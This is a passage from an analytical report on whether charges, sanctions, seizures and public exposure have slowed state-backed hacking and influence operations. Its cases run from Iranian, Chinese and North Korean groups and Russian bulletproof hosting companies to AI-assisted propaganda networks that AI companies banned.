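Robert told Reuters in May 2025 that he had retired. The following month, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, he contacted the news agency again. He claimed to have about 100 gigabytes of emails from people close to Trump, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and talked about selling them.

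The charges may have contributed to the silence, but the election had also ended, which made the emails less useful to Iran. The bombing then gave Tehran a new reason to embarrass the president. In the inequality set out earlier, the benefit, B, fell after the vote and rose again in June, while the penalty for the three men stayed the same. The timing of the silence and its end fits the changes in benefit better than it fits the punishment.

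### The Mabna Institute and a failed prediction

Officials rarely predict in public that a particular indictment will deter anyone, but Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, did so on 23 March 2018, when prosecutors charged nine Iranians who worked with the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company. He said in the U.S. Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* that the case would "deter similar crimes". The Treasury sanctioned the institute on the same day. Its hackers had sent deceptive emails to more than 100,000 professors around the world since 2013, got into about 8,000 accounts and taken more than 31 terabytes of research. They worked partly for the Revolutionary Guards and also sold papers to Iranian customers.

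When a reporter asked for evidence that deterrence was working, Rosenstein replied, "You don't see the attacks that have ..." according to Nextgov's *The Big Message in the Iranian Cyber Indictments*. For that reason, a quiet year would not have confirmed his prediction. Evidence against it came in August 2018, five months after the charges, when the security company Secureworks found fake login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries and linked them to the same hackers. Secureworks found another campaign against at least 60 universities in the summer of 2019.

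Broader sanctions on Iran may have made stealing the papers more attractive. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thought one aim of the theft was to obtain research that sanctions had denied to Iran.

In August 2026 prosecutors charged 17 people in the case, including the original nine. The U.S. Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) refers to "continued efforts" by the institute, but some of the conduct it describes predates the 2018 charges and so is not evidence for or against deterrence. The university campaign still ends in December 2017, and the example given of a further target is the television company HBO, which hackers broke into that same year.

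When the Treasury announced sanctions a week later, officials said three hackers had been stealing data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks since at least late 2023 (Starks, 2026, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*). Two of the three were among the 17 people charged, and neither had been charged in 2018. Behzad Mesri, whom the Treasury described as one of the group's leaders, had been under sanctions since 2018. The prediction therefore failed for Mesri and the two newcomers. There is less public evidence on whether the original nine are still hacking.

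Mabna did change its main customer. The 2018 charges concerned work for the Revolutionary Guards, while the Treasury linked the recent attacks to the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, Iran's civilian spy agency. The Treasury also said some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work and had attacked Iranian companies. Nguyen had already described a shift towards profit among Iranian hackers, and Mabna's persistence fits her view of profit-seekers. But its hackers were selling stolen papers before 2018, so the charges probably didn't create the profit motive.

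### Chinese police and Spamouflage

On 17 April 2023 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn used laws against threats and harassment to charge 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. They accused the officers of using thousands of fake social media accounts to harass Chinese dissidents in the United States and to spread propaganda on subjects such as Covid-19 and the murder of George Floyd. The officers worked for a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, and all were believed to be in China.

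Researchers already knew of a large pro-Beijing network that they called Spamouflage, because it hid political posts among spam. In August 2023 Meta announced it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to the network, which also operated on more than 50 other platforms and forums. Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, which fits the criminal case but does not prove that the 34 officers ran Spamouflage. The network is therefore an imperfect test of the charges' effect.

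Google's figures show no collapse in activity by the network it calls Dragonbridge. Google disrupted more than 50,000 instances of that activity in 2022, more than 65,000 in 2023, and more than 10,000 in the first three months of 2024, a rate of about 40,000 a year. The lower rate could mean the network had slowed down, but the figures count removals, which come in bursts. Most of what Google deleted had hardly any audience.

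The operators changed their methods. By April 2024, a year after the charges, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found a small group of accounts posing as American Trump supporters. Some attracted real users, which the network had almost never done before. In September 2024 the research company Graphika described 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that pretended to be American voters, soldiers or news outlets. One TikTok video reached about 1.5 million views. Microsoft found the network attacking Republican candidates for Congress who had criticised China.

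Dissidents and their supporters remained targets. In early 2025 Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts had posed as the human rights group Safeguard Defenders after the floods in Valencia and called for the overthrow of the Spanish government. The group, which is based in Spain, had exposed Chinese police stations abroad. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert online campaigns.

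The operators probably switched to fewer, more convincing accounts because people had ignored them for years. An officer deterred by the indictment would more likely have stopped harassing dissidents than learned to sound like an American. The charges may still have helped defenders, since prosecutors described how the task force organised its work, and Meta made its public statement about law enforcement only four months later.

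Prosecutors had more success with people inside the United States. On the same day, they charged two New York men with running a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan. The FBI arrested both, and one pleaded guilty in December 2024.

### North Korean thefts

In September 2018 the United States charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the Sony hack, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry ransomware attack. In February 2021 prosecutors charged him again, along with two colleagues, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and accused the three of trying to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion from banks, companies and cryptocurrency businesses.

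Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korean hackers' annual thefts fell after the 2018 charges, from about $520 million to about $270 million in 2019. But one or two large thefts can determine a year's total, and by 2021 it had risen to about $430 million. In March 2022, thirteen months after the second set of charges, the hackers stole about $600 million in one theft from Ronin, a network used by the online game Axie Infinity. The annual total was about $1.7 billion in 2022 and about $2 billion in 2025.

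Growth in cryptocurrency explains some of the increase in North Korea's thefts, since there was more to steal and the coins were worth more. Even so, the charges do not seem to have discouraged the government, which went on to steal several times as much.

Cashing out stolen cryptocurrency seems to have become harder for North Korea. Participants at the RUSI meeting said that sanctions and seizures had made it far more difficult. Chainalysis found that North Korean hackers sent 21% of their stolen funds through mixers in 2019, 42% in 2020 and 65% in 2021. A mixer pools many customers' coins so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose are whose. The hackers have to pay fees and wait, so their growing use of mixers suggests that simpler routes had become riskier. At the end of 2021 they were also still holding about $170 million from 49 earlier thefts, although they may have chosen to wait.

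The Treasury then sanctioned the mixers Blender, in May 2022, and Tornado Cash, that August. North Korean hackers moved to a service called Sinbad, which the analysis company Elliptic thought was probably Blender under a new name. The Treasury sanctioned Sinbad in November 2023. In March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list after losing an appeal.

North Korean hackers can still launder very large sums. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, had lost track of about 28%, and had seen less than 4% frozen. Tracing makes the stolen cryptocurrency harder to sell, but the hackers still control what hasn't been frozen.

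North Korea's revenue can also rise while laundering gets harder. If it kept 80% of what it stole in 2021 and only 40% in 2025 (both shares are invented for illustration), it would have kept about $340 million in 2021 and about $800 million in 2025, based on Chainalysis's totals. Given the 80% share in 2021, the regime would have ended up with less money in 2025 only if it had kept less than about 17% that year.

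### Why the outcomes differed

| Actor | Measure | About a year later | What the change looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emennet Pasargad (Iran) | US sanctions, February 2019 | New name; campaign against the 2020 election after 18 months | Renaming |
| Emennet Pasargad | Charges and sanctions, November 2021 | Hacking and leaking, mostly against Israel | Other targets, later renaming; perhaps slightly slower |
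| Trump campaign hackers (Iran) | Charges and sanctions, September 2024 | "Robert" offered more emails after nine months | A pause, probably because the election was over |
| Mabna Institute (Iran) | Charges and sanctions, March 2018 | Fake login pages for at least 60 universities | No visible slowing |
| Chinese police, Spamouflage | Charges, April 2023 | Accounts posing as Trump supporters | New methods; no clear slowing |
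| North Korean hackers | Charges, September 2018 | Smaller thefts in 2019, which grew again afterwards | Possible brief slowing |
| North Korean hackers | Charges, February 2021 | About $600 million stolen in one raid | Theft not slowed; laundering harder |

None of the rows shows an operation stopping. North Korean laundering slowed most clearly, because its operators depend most on businesses that Washington can threaten. Stolen coins are of little use until an exchange or broker accepts them, and many of those businesses need Western banks or customers. Emennet needed servers, which it could rent through a front company. The Chinese police needed little more than social media accounts, which cost almost nothing and are not affected by asset freezes, so Meta and Google could hinder them far more than the Treasury could.

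The operators' employers also had no reason to punish them for being named. According to the American complaint, the 912 group tracked its members' performance and rewarded those who ran several fake identities without the platforms catching them. An officer whose accounts survived could therefore do well at work even if American prosecutors charged him. Shirinkar was still in charge six years after the Treasury first listed him. North Korea's hackers bring in foreign currency for a government that has few other ways to earn it, so their superiors have a strong reason to protect them.

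Iran is the clearest example of existing penalties weakening new ones. The Treasury announced its August 2026 sanctions on Iranian hackers as part of what Secretary Scott Bessent called an "economic D-Day", about six months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*, reported that prosecutors had charged four of the five people in the cyber part of the package the week before. No Iranian minister could have avoided the wider package by calling off a few hackers, so p0 was almost as high as p1, as it was for Russia. Much the same is true of North Korea.

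China had far more to lose, as it had shown in 2015, when the threat of sanctions helped bring Xi to an agreement on commercial hacking. But the 2023 charges targeted only 34 police officers, who were unlikely to leave the country, and put none of China's trade at risk.

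## What do these measures achieve when the state does not stop?

Charges and sanctions can make an operation slower, more expensive and riskier even if the government behind it carries on. They do this mostly by hurting the private businesses and people the operation relies on, and the effect often wears off quickly. Hinck and Maurer concluded in 2020 that criminal charges did not seem to hurt hostile governments enough to make them stop, but they still saw value in bringing them. They called this approach "persistent enforcement", echoing "persistent engagement", the US military's policy of confronting foreign hackers continually instead of waiting for a major attack. On this view, each indictment sets the hackers back, for example by helping defenders recognise a tool or by making it risky for the hackers to travel to Europe, and these setbacks add up as long as the charges keep coming.

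The losses these measures cause add up only if operators can't recover from one before the next arrives, so the speed of recovery is the thing to look for in each case.

### Published evidence and seized servers

An indictment shows defenders how a group works, but it tends to arrive late. In 2018, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that described hacking between 2011 and 2015, and by the time it was public the hackers had probably replaced most of the tools in it. Hinck and Maurer think technical alerts are a better way to share such details.

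Governments now often publish an alert alongside the penalty. When Britain sanctioned the hosting company Media Land on 19 November 2025, its National Cyber Security Centre and foreign counterparts issued advice on defending against such companies the same day, according to Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2025). In May 2026, European police took down the website of First VPN, a service that ransomware gangs used to hide their locations, and the FBI later published a description of the service's methods alongside the sanctions that followed, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

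An alert that lists internet addresses goes out of date within weeks. After the United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, some of its addresses moved to a newly created network, so a firewall that blocked Aeza's old network would have let them through. The security company Silent Push detected the move on 20 July because it was tracking the addresses themselves. A description of how a group behaves stays useful longer, since habits are harder to change than addresses. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks any of this advice prevented.

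Seizures take effect at once, but their impact depends on what the police seize. In October 2026 the FBI took over the home page of Virtualine, a bulletproof host that had also traded under at least five other names (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). Taking the page makes it harder for new customers to find the company, but does not by itself affect the machines it rents out. Seizing the servers also hurts existing customers, because they can lose their data, but police can do that only where the servers are within their reach.

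### Travel, careers and arrests

Hinck and Maurer write that exposure may limit a hacker's travel, damage their reputation, put off a future employer or discourage others from signing up. Naming some people sometimes exposes many more. In October 2018 the American, British and Dutch governments named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who had targeted anti-doping bodies and the world's chemical weapons watchdog. The investigative group Bellingcat then used the names to find a list of 305 apparent GRU officers in a vehicle registration database.

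Evidence that exposure has made recruitment difficult is much harder to find. Several participants at the meeting on which RUSI based its report on cyber sanctions said that Russian operatives had sometimes won praise at home after Western governments sanctioned them. A contractor who hopes to work abroad has more to lose than an officer with a pension, but no one has shown that Russian or Chinese contracting firms now pay more for staff.

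Arrests are rare, and publicizing the charges makes them rarer. The clearest success against an intelligence officer is the case of Xu Yanjun of China's Ministry of State Security. The American charges against him were still secret when he travelled to Belgium to meet a source, and Belgian police arrested him there in April 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport on a sealed American charge of hacking for the same ministry. He said it was a case of mistaken identity.

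Governments don't always prosecute the foreign agents they catch. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers during an operation against the chemical weapons watchdog and put them on a plane home. The Dutch prime minister later explained that the case had not been a criminal inquiry.

One measure can undermine another, as the case of Media Land's boss, Alexander Volosovik, illustrates. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted him in 2024 and kept the indictment sealed until July 2026. If they were waiting for him to travel, the sanctions of November 2025 had already warned him against it.

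### Making a name toxic

One participant in the RUSI meeting described what sanctions can realistically achieve as "toxification", meaning that the sanctioned person becomes dangerous to deal with. A bank, cryptocurrency exchange or hosting company that keeps serving that person risks penalties or bad publicity, and other criminals worry that the police are watching. If enough of them stop dealing with the sanctioned person, he or she has to work with fewer and worse partners.

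The participants thought these measures affect some people far more than others. Intelligence officers have few dealings with Western businesses, so an asset freeze hardly affects them. Enablers, such as hosting companies, data brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, are easier to hurt because they depend on selling to other businesses. Criminal groups are even more vulnerable because their trade depends on a reputation for reliability.

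This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. RUSI's paper reports the first meeting of its Cyber Sanctions Taskforce, in September 2025, supplemented by official documents and earlier research. The speakers took part on condition that their remarks would not be attributed. They included current and former officials, who had an interest in the sanctions looking useful. RUSI says there is little consistent data on whether sanctions freeze assets or reduce attacks.

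Its best example is LockBit, once the most active ransomware group in the world. LockBit rented its software to other criminals, known as affiliates, who broke into networks and shared the ransoms. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its website and servers. In May the American, British and Australian governments named and sanctioned the Russian they said ran it. That month Britain's National Crime Agency said the average number of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February, and the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69.

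The agency was assessing its own operation. Most of that fall came before the sanctions, so the seizure probably contributed more to it than they did. The sanctions did directly discourage payment, because an American or British victim who pays a listed person may be breaking the law. That gives victims a reason to refuse and affiliates a reason to work for someone else. Even so, LockBit was back online within days of the raid and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

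A state has much less to fear from a toxic name than a ransomware gang does. LockBit's affiliates could move to a rival gang, but a GRU officer can't take his skills to another country's service without defecting. The GRU's money comes from the Russian budget, not from ransom payments, and its reputation at home may improve when Washington accuses it. Sanctions can do this kind of damage to a government only where it buys from outside suppliers that have other customers to lose.

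### Two hosting companies

Stark Industries and Aeza are good tests of the claim about enablers because both were commercial suppliers to Russian operations. Stark appeared in Britain two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) used its servers for attacks, and The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) reports that Stark hosted websites tied to Doppelganger. Aeza, based in St Petersburg, also hosted parts of Doppelganger, along with ransomware gangs and sellers of password-stealing software.

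The timeline for Stark up to June 2025 comes from *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future. The early Aeza dates come from a later Recorded Future report (2025) and from Silent Push.

| Company | Date | Days from listing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | 13 April 2025 | −37 | Most of a set of Russian address blocks move to a new Russian company |
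| Stark | 8 May 2025 | −12 | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports the planned listing |
| Stark | 20 May 2025 | 0 | EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers behind it |
| Stark | 29 May 2025 | +9 | Parent company relaunches as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch firm |
| Stark | 24 June 2025 | +35 | New network opens under the new name |
| Stark | 18 May 2026 | +363 | Dutch police arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |
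| Aeza | 1 July 2025 | 0 | US sanctions; a Serbian company registers within hours and starts taking over addresses |
| Aeza | 20 July 2025 | +19 | Other addresses start moving to the network of Hypercore, a British front company |
| Aeza | 19 November 2025 | +141 | US and UK sanction Hypercore; US also lists the Serbian firm |

Stark had moved part of its network before anyone outside the EU's institutions should have known about the sanctions, and a leak gave it another twelve days to prepare. The EU also left out the parent company, PQ.Hosting, which ran the service. Recorded Future judged the sanctions on Stark largely ineffective. Aeza had no visible warning, yet it found somewhere to move its American addresses in less than a day, and the US took twenty weeks to sanction the replacements.

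The stigma of sanctions did little to drive away Aeza's suppliers either. The British company DataCamp ended its contract in 2024, almost a year before the American sanctions and shortly after the Swedish non-profit Qurium published an investigation of the hosts behind Doppelganger. Aeza replaced it with aurologic, a German company that connects smaller networks to the rest of the internet. In November 2025, four months after the US listing, about half of Aeza's main address blocks still reached the internet through aurologic. Aurologic's chief executive had said that Aeza Group was not a direct customer, that aurologic received few complaints and that it complied with German law.

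He may have been right about the law, since American sanctions do not bind a German company as EU sanctions would. The EU had still not sanctioned Aeza when VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, looked into it. A European supplier therefore faced commercial risk in serving Aeza but had no general duty to stop.

In October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (roughly, "Seven Troubles, One Rebranding") that investigators had found Aeza's network under new names, and that it had grown from 6,400 internet addresses to 137,000 in four years. Most of that period came before the sanctions, so the total can't show whether growth slowed afterwards, but it makes it hard to believe that the sanctions crippled the company.

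Dutch investigators later dealt a much heavier blow to the firm that had taken over Stark's network. They arrested its director and the founder of MIRhosting, which connected the firm to the internet, and suspect both of making resources available to a sanctioned company. According to data reviewed by the newspaper de Volkskrant and cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the two firms' networks were the most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies during an election week in November 2025. MIRhosting said it had found no sign of this in its traffic. Its founder denies evading sanctions and says the equipment and customers had been transferred before the sanctions listing.

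The EU listing seems not to have cut Stark off, but to have provided the basis for arrests a year later. Without it, renting servers to Stark's owners would not have been a sanctions offence. The police could act because the arrested men, the data centres and the machines were all in the Netherlands. The seizure also harmed customers, who were told that the data on the servers was lost for good.

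None of this was possible in St Petersburg. Only Russian authorities are known to have detained the heads of Aeza and Media Land, and they did so for their own reasons. In April 2025 they arrested Aeza's co-founders over an online drug market, but the company kept operating. A Moscow court put Media Land's head, Volosovik, under house arrest in a payment fraud case that became public in April 2026, and the company's service for hiding criminal websites broke down.

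Intel 471 then followed 2,240 of that service's web domains. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those, or 52% of the original number, still ran on Volosovik's known servers. Some of the 801 lost domains might have disappeared anyway, because criminals abandon web addresses all the time, and Intel 471 gives no figure for how many would have vanished in two ordinary months. Former resellers quickly offered replacements, one of them for $80 a domain. Another 84 domains moved to Cloudflare, a large American company that answers court orders. Pushing criminals towards such companies was one aim of the advice that American agencies issued with the November 2025 sanctions, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

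RUSI's participants were right that governments can hurt enablers more easily than officers, but a sanctions listing alone did little to either hosting provider. The enablers whom Western governments hurt most lived where Western police could arrest them. Where police cannot reach them, the best option may be to press a legitimate supplier, such as a network operator, that can close an enabler's account immediately, as AI companies do when they ban an operation.

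### What an accusation can cost

Publicity can help the accused. The Social Design Agency used Western exposure to impress its clients in the Kremlin. Hinck and Maurer cite the law professor Jack Goldsmith's argument that blaming Russia for the 2016 election interference may have made it seem more powerful than it was. When an influence operation is meant to make voters doubt their elections, an official announcement about it can spread that doubt to people who never saw the fake posts.

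Accusations also show other operators which mistakes to avoid, because American indictments have reproduced hackers' photographs, internet searches and chats with their bosses. The same details persuade sceptics and help defenders, so a government that withheld them would lose those benefits. Hinck and Maurer see some gain in this, because hackers who follow stricter rules to avoid detection work more slowly, but those hackers also become harder to catch.

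A weak penalty may even make matters worse. Hinck and Maurer mention an Israeli experiment in which nurseries started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could pay for. A ministry that has seen dozens of its officers indicted in the United States without further consequences likewise knows that it risks little by running another operation.

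Targeted states can also retaliate. In 2020 Hinck and Maurer wrote that no adversary had yet brought charges against American officials, although Russia had sanctioned some over the extradition of a Russian hacker. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals with hacking. The next month, police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered a reward for help catching three people they described as agents of America's National Security Agency. They accused the three of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin had hosted that February, and said two American universities were involved.

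China had been publishing reports on alleged American hacking for years, so it may have taken this step anyway. But the format was plainly familiar, with named individuals, a list of offences and a reward. The Chinese police offered far less supporting detail than an American indictment does. That may not matter to people in countries that distrust both governments, because they see two powers accusing each other of the same thing. The three Americans, if they exist under those names, now also have countries to avoid.

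Frequent accusations may also change whom a state employs. Governments use contractors and criminals partly so they can deny responsibility. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil, using a model published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2022, argues that this advantage shrinks when victims blame the state regardless of who did the hacking. Outsiders can also leak, steal for themselves or attack the wrong targets, so a government that is blamed either way has less reason to use them.

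That improves deterrence if the state is reliably blamed for attacks it ordered through contractors, because p1 in the earlier inequality rises. But if the state is also blamed for attacks by criminals it does not control, p0 rises too, and it gains nothing by holding back. Russia and China still use outsiders heavily, which suggests either that denial still works well enough or that they mainly want the extra skills and staff.

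### When to accuse, and whether it builds norms

The political scientists Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that an accusation can succeed only if the government has a consistent goal. They say the government must also weigh the likely backlash case by case, and understand its allies' positions, the operation, the group behind it, the law and the wider politics.

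Sticking to one goal is hard because the usual goals conflict. Arresting someone requires secrecy, as the Xu case shows. Helping defenders requires sharing technical details as early as possible. Impressing allies requires a joint announcement with several countries, which takes months to arrange. For an influence operation, the right response also depends on the size of the audience. If hardly anyone has seen the fake accounts, it usually makes more sense to have the platform delete them quietly. If stolen emails are about to reach journalists, editors will know who is supplying them if the government makes an early accusation.

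Some scholars think accusations should not be judged one at a time. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that each official accusation marks a kind of behaviour as unacceptable, and that many accusations together can create a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. It draws on EuRepoC's records of accusations from 2000 to 2023 and on Iran's cyber-attack on Albania in July 2022, which knocked government services offline. Albania cut diplomatic relations that September, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days hackers attacked Albania's border control system, and Albania blamed Iran again. The response failed as deterrence, but on the norm-building view it matters more that several governments condemned the same act in the same terms.

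Hinck and Maurer make a similar case for indictments, which describe specific acts, while diplomatic agreements tend to be vague. They cite the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the law professor Duncan Hollis, who think accusations could help shape customary international law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding. But if accusations help make the rules, failing to accuse does too, and once charges become routine, an attack that leads to none may look permitted.

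More governments are willing to make accusations of hacking. RUSI lists France's first attribution to Russian military intelligence in April 2025, Czechia's accusation against China in May and Singapore's statement in July. These cases do not show that hacking has become less common.

Better evidence of a norm would be a state giving up a type of operation even against countries too weak to punish it. If it spared only the United States, fear of punishment would explain its restraint just as well. China's retreat from commercial hacking after 2014 does not provide this evidence. In November 2015 the G20 governments, including China, endorsed a ban on commercial cyber theft, which is about as close as anyone has come to a written norm. But some of the hacking had shifted to targets in other countries, and the commercial theft later resumed.

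A norm would also have to bind the governments making the accusations. The United States could credibly condemn commercial theft because it says it does not steal secrets for its own companies. Its position on covert influence is weaker. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid-19 vaccine. Until governments that condemn such campaigns agree to stop running them, Beijing and Moscow have little reason to believe that the accusations reflect a rule that applies to everyone.

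## What happened to state influence operations that used AI once they were exposed?

Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that researchers tracked after exposure continued, usually with some change of tools. Governments took legal action against two of them, both Russian. In the other cases, an AI company banned the operators' accounts and published a report, and sometimes a social media platform also removed accounts.

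### The bot farm

On 9 July 2024 American authorities seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian "bot farm", a large set of fake accounts controlled by a single program. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the broadcaster RT developed the system and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, operated it. The operators used AI to invent the people behind the accounts, many of them supposedly American, and used the accounts to promote Russian government positions.

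The operators used the two domains to create the email addresses they needed to open accounts. Prosecutors seized the domains under sanctions and money-laundering law but announced no charges. X suspended the accounts that were still active. On the same day, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of the software, Meliorator, so other platforms could look for it.

The FSB lost this network almost immediately. It is unclear whether it built another. The agencies said Meliorator worked only on X as of June 2024 but that its makers probably meant to extend it to other platforms, so a year without new activity found on X could mean that the operators had moved. X has also charged researchers for most access to its data since 2023, which makes new fake accounts harder for outsiders to find. RT had other covert projects running at the time, including Tenet Media,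 which prosecutors exposed two months later.

### A server in a Moscow organisation's flat

In the second case, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) and its director, Valery Korovin, on 31 December 2024. The nationalist ideologue Aleksandr Dugin founded the Moscow organisation. The Treasury said that the GRU directed and paid for CGE's work against the 2024 American election.

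CGE's staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly. They spread them over at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that each site seemed to confirm the others' stories. They also doctored a video to support a false accusation against a vice-presidential candidate. The Treasury did not name the candidate, but GZERO Media noted that American intelligence officials had already linked a Russian group to a video making false sexual assault allegations against Tim Walz.

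CGE built its own server to run its AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. The GRU paid for the server and helped pay the rent on the flat that housed it. No foreign company could cut off these tools, whereas an operator who depends on ChatGPT can suddenly lose access. The sanctions could not shut down the server either, but they could affect the helpers inside the United States whom the GRU was also paying, because an American who takes CGE's money now breaks the law. Dugin had been under American sanctions since 2015, and the GRU since 2016.

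### Storm-1516 after the sanctions

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian network that it has not fully identified. The network typically stages a video, often with an actor posing as a whistleblower, places the story on a fake news site and gets influencers to repeat it. The Treasury did not mention Storm-1516 when it sanctioned CGE, and a few days later GZERO Media asked whether the two were connected.

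Officials in France, Britain and Germany have since linked the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) to the Russian influence network Storm-1516. In May 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, published a study of 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. It described CGE and an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as part of the network. Britain sanctioned CGE on 9 December 2025 and said its leaders were involved in Storm-1516. Three days later, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over the network's interference in its election and named CGE and the GRU.

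The connection between CGE and Storm-1516 is therefore fairly secure, though the governments have published only part of their evidence and may have shared some of it with one another. VIGINUM also found other participants in the network, including John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow who runs many of the fake news sites, and a foundation that Prigozhin had set up. So a Storm-1516 story from 2025 shows that the network survived, but not that CGE's staff made the story.

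The network was active within weeks of the Treasury's announcement. It spread false accusations against leading politicians before Germany's election on 23 February 2025, and German officials blamed it for videos that falsely showed ballot papers in Leipzig without the far-right AfD. Some of this material must have been in preparation before the sanctions, so the websites created later are better evidence that the network kept operating. Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that Dougan's operation had created at least 200 new sites since March, for readers in the United States, France, Canada and elsewhere, and was writing articles with altered copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on its own machines.

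The Treasury's figure for 2024 was at least 100 sites. The two counts may not cover the same things, so the network may not have tripled, but it is very unlikely to have shrunk. On 15 December 2025 the EU sanctioned Dougan. In February 2026 French officials accused Storm-1516 of using a site that imitated the newspaper France-Soir to publish a false report tying President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

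The American sanctions may have made life harder for the people the GRU was paying in the United States, but nobody has published evidence either way. The sanctions had no visible effect on the published stories.

### How analysts rate impact

OpenAI and several other investigators grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 while he was at the research company Graphika. He later joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

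| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities |
| 4 | News media outside the platforms pick it up |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person repeats it or responds to it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

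As Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains, the scale lets analysts judge an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. This is its main convenience but also a limitation. An operation can reach Category 5 because one politician comments on a story that few people read, while a campaign that quietly persuades fifty officials might never leave Category 1. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and works poorly for others.

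OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published on 30 May, covered five operations. OpenAI rated none of them above Category 2 and found that none had gained a significantly larger audience through its services. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 operations, about one a month, and had given its first Category 5 rating.

### Two operations that came back

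The Iranian network that Microsoft calls Storm-2035 (unrelated to Storm-1516) ran websites that posed as left-wing and right-wing American news outlets. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts on 16 August 2024. The network had used them to write articles and comments on subjects including the American election and the war in Gaza, but hardly anyone had shared this material.

Less than a year later, the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the network under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity". The accounts were writing short posts in English and Spanish for supposed residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela, on topics including American immigration policy and Scottish independence. OpenAI banned them again. The first ban may have delayed the operators, but it did not stop them from returning to the same company's product.

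Other fake accounts that supported Scottish independence fell silent in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and Iranians lost most of their internet access. The Israeli company Cyabra found that the network it was watching resumed posting after about two weeks, with messages supporting Iran. If a Western government had indicted someone just before the war, the indictment would have appeared to stop the accounts.

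A Russian operation called "Stop News" returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. At the time, it was using an unusual number of AI-generated images on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the operators, who seemed to work for a marketing company, had returned to the same fake outlets and were now mostly generating text. They also asked ChatGPT for scripts and for video prompts to use in other companies' products, and an AI-generated newsreader presented the results on TikTok and YouTube.

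VIGINUM had noticed the same change, and wrote that the use of AI images "has fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. This is one of the clearest effects of public exposure in the record. The operators largely stopped using the images that made them easy to recognise, but they continued the campaign. Exposure did not shrink their audience much, because it was already small. By August 2025 the operation's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views over 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them.

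OpenAI first rated Stop News too high, putting it in Category 3 largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their articles to the sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

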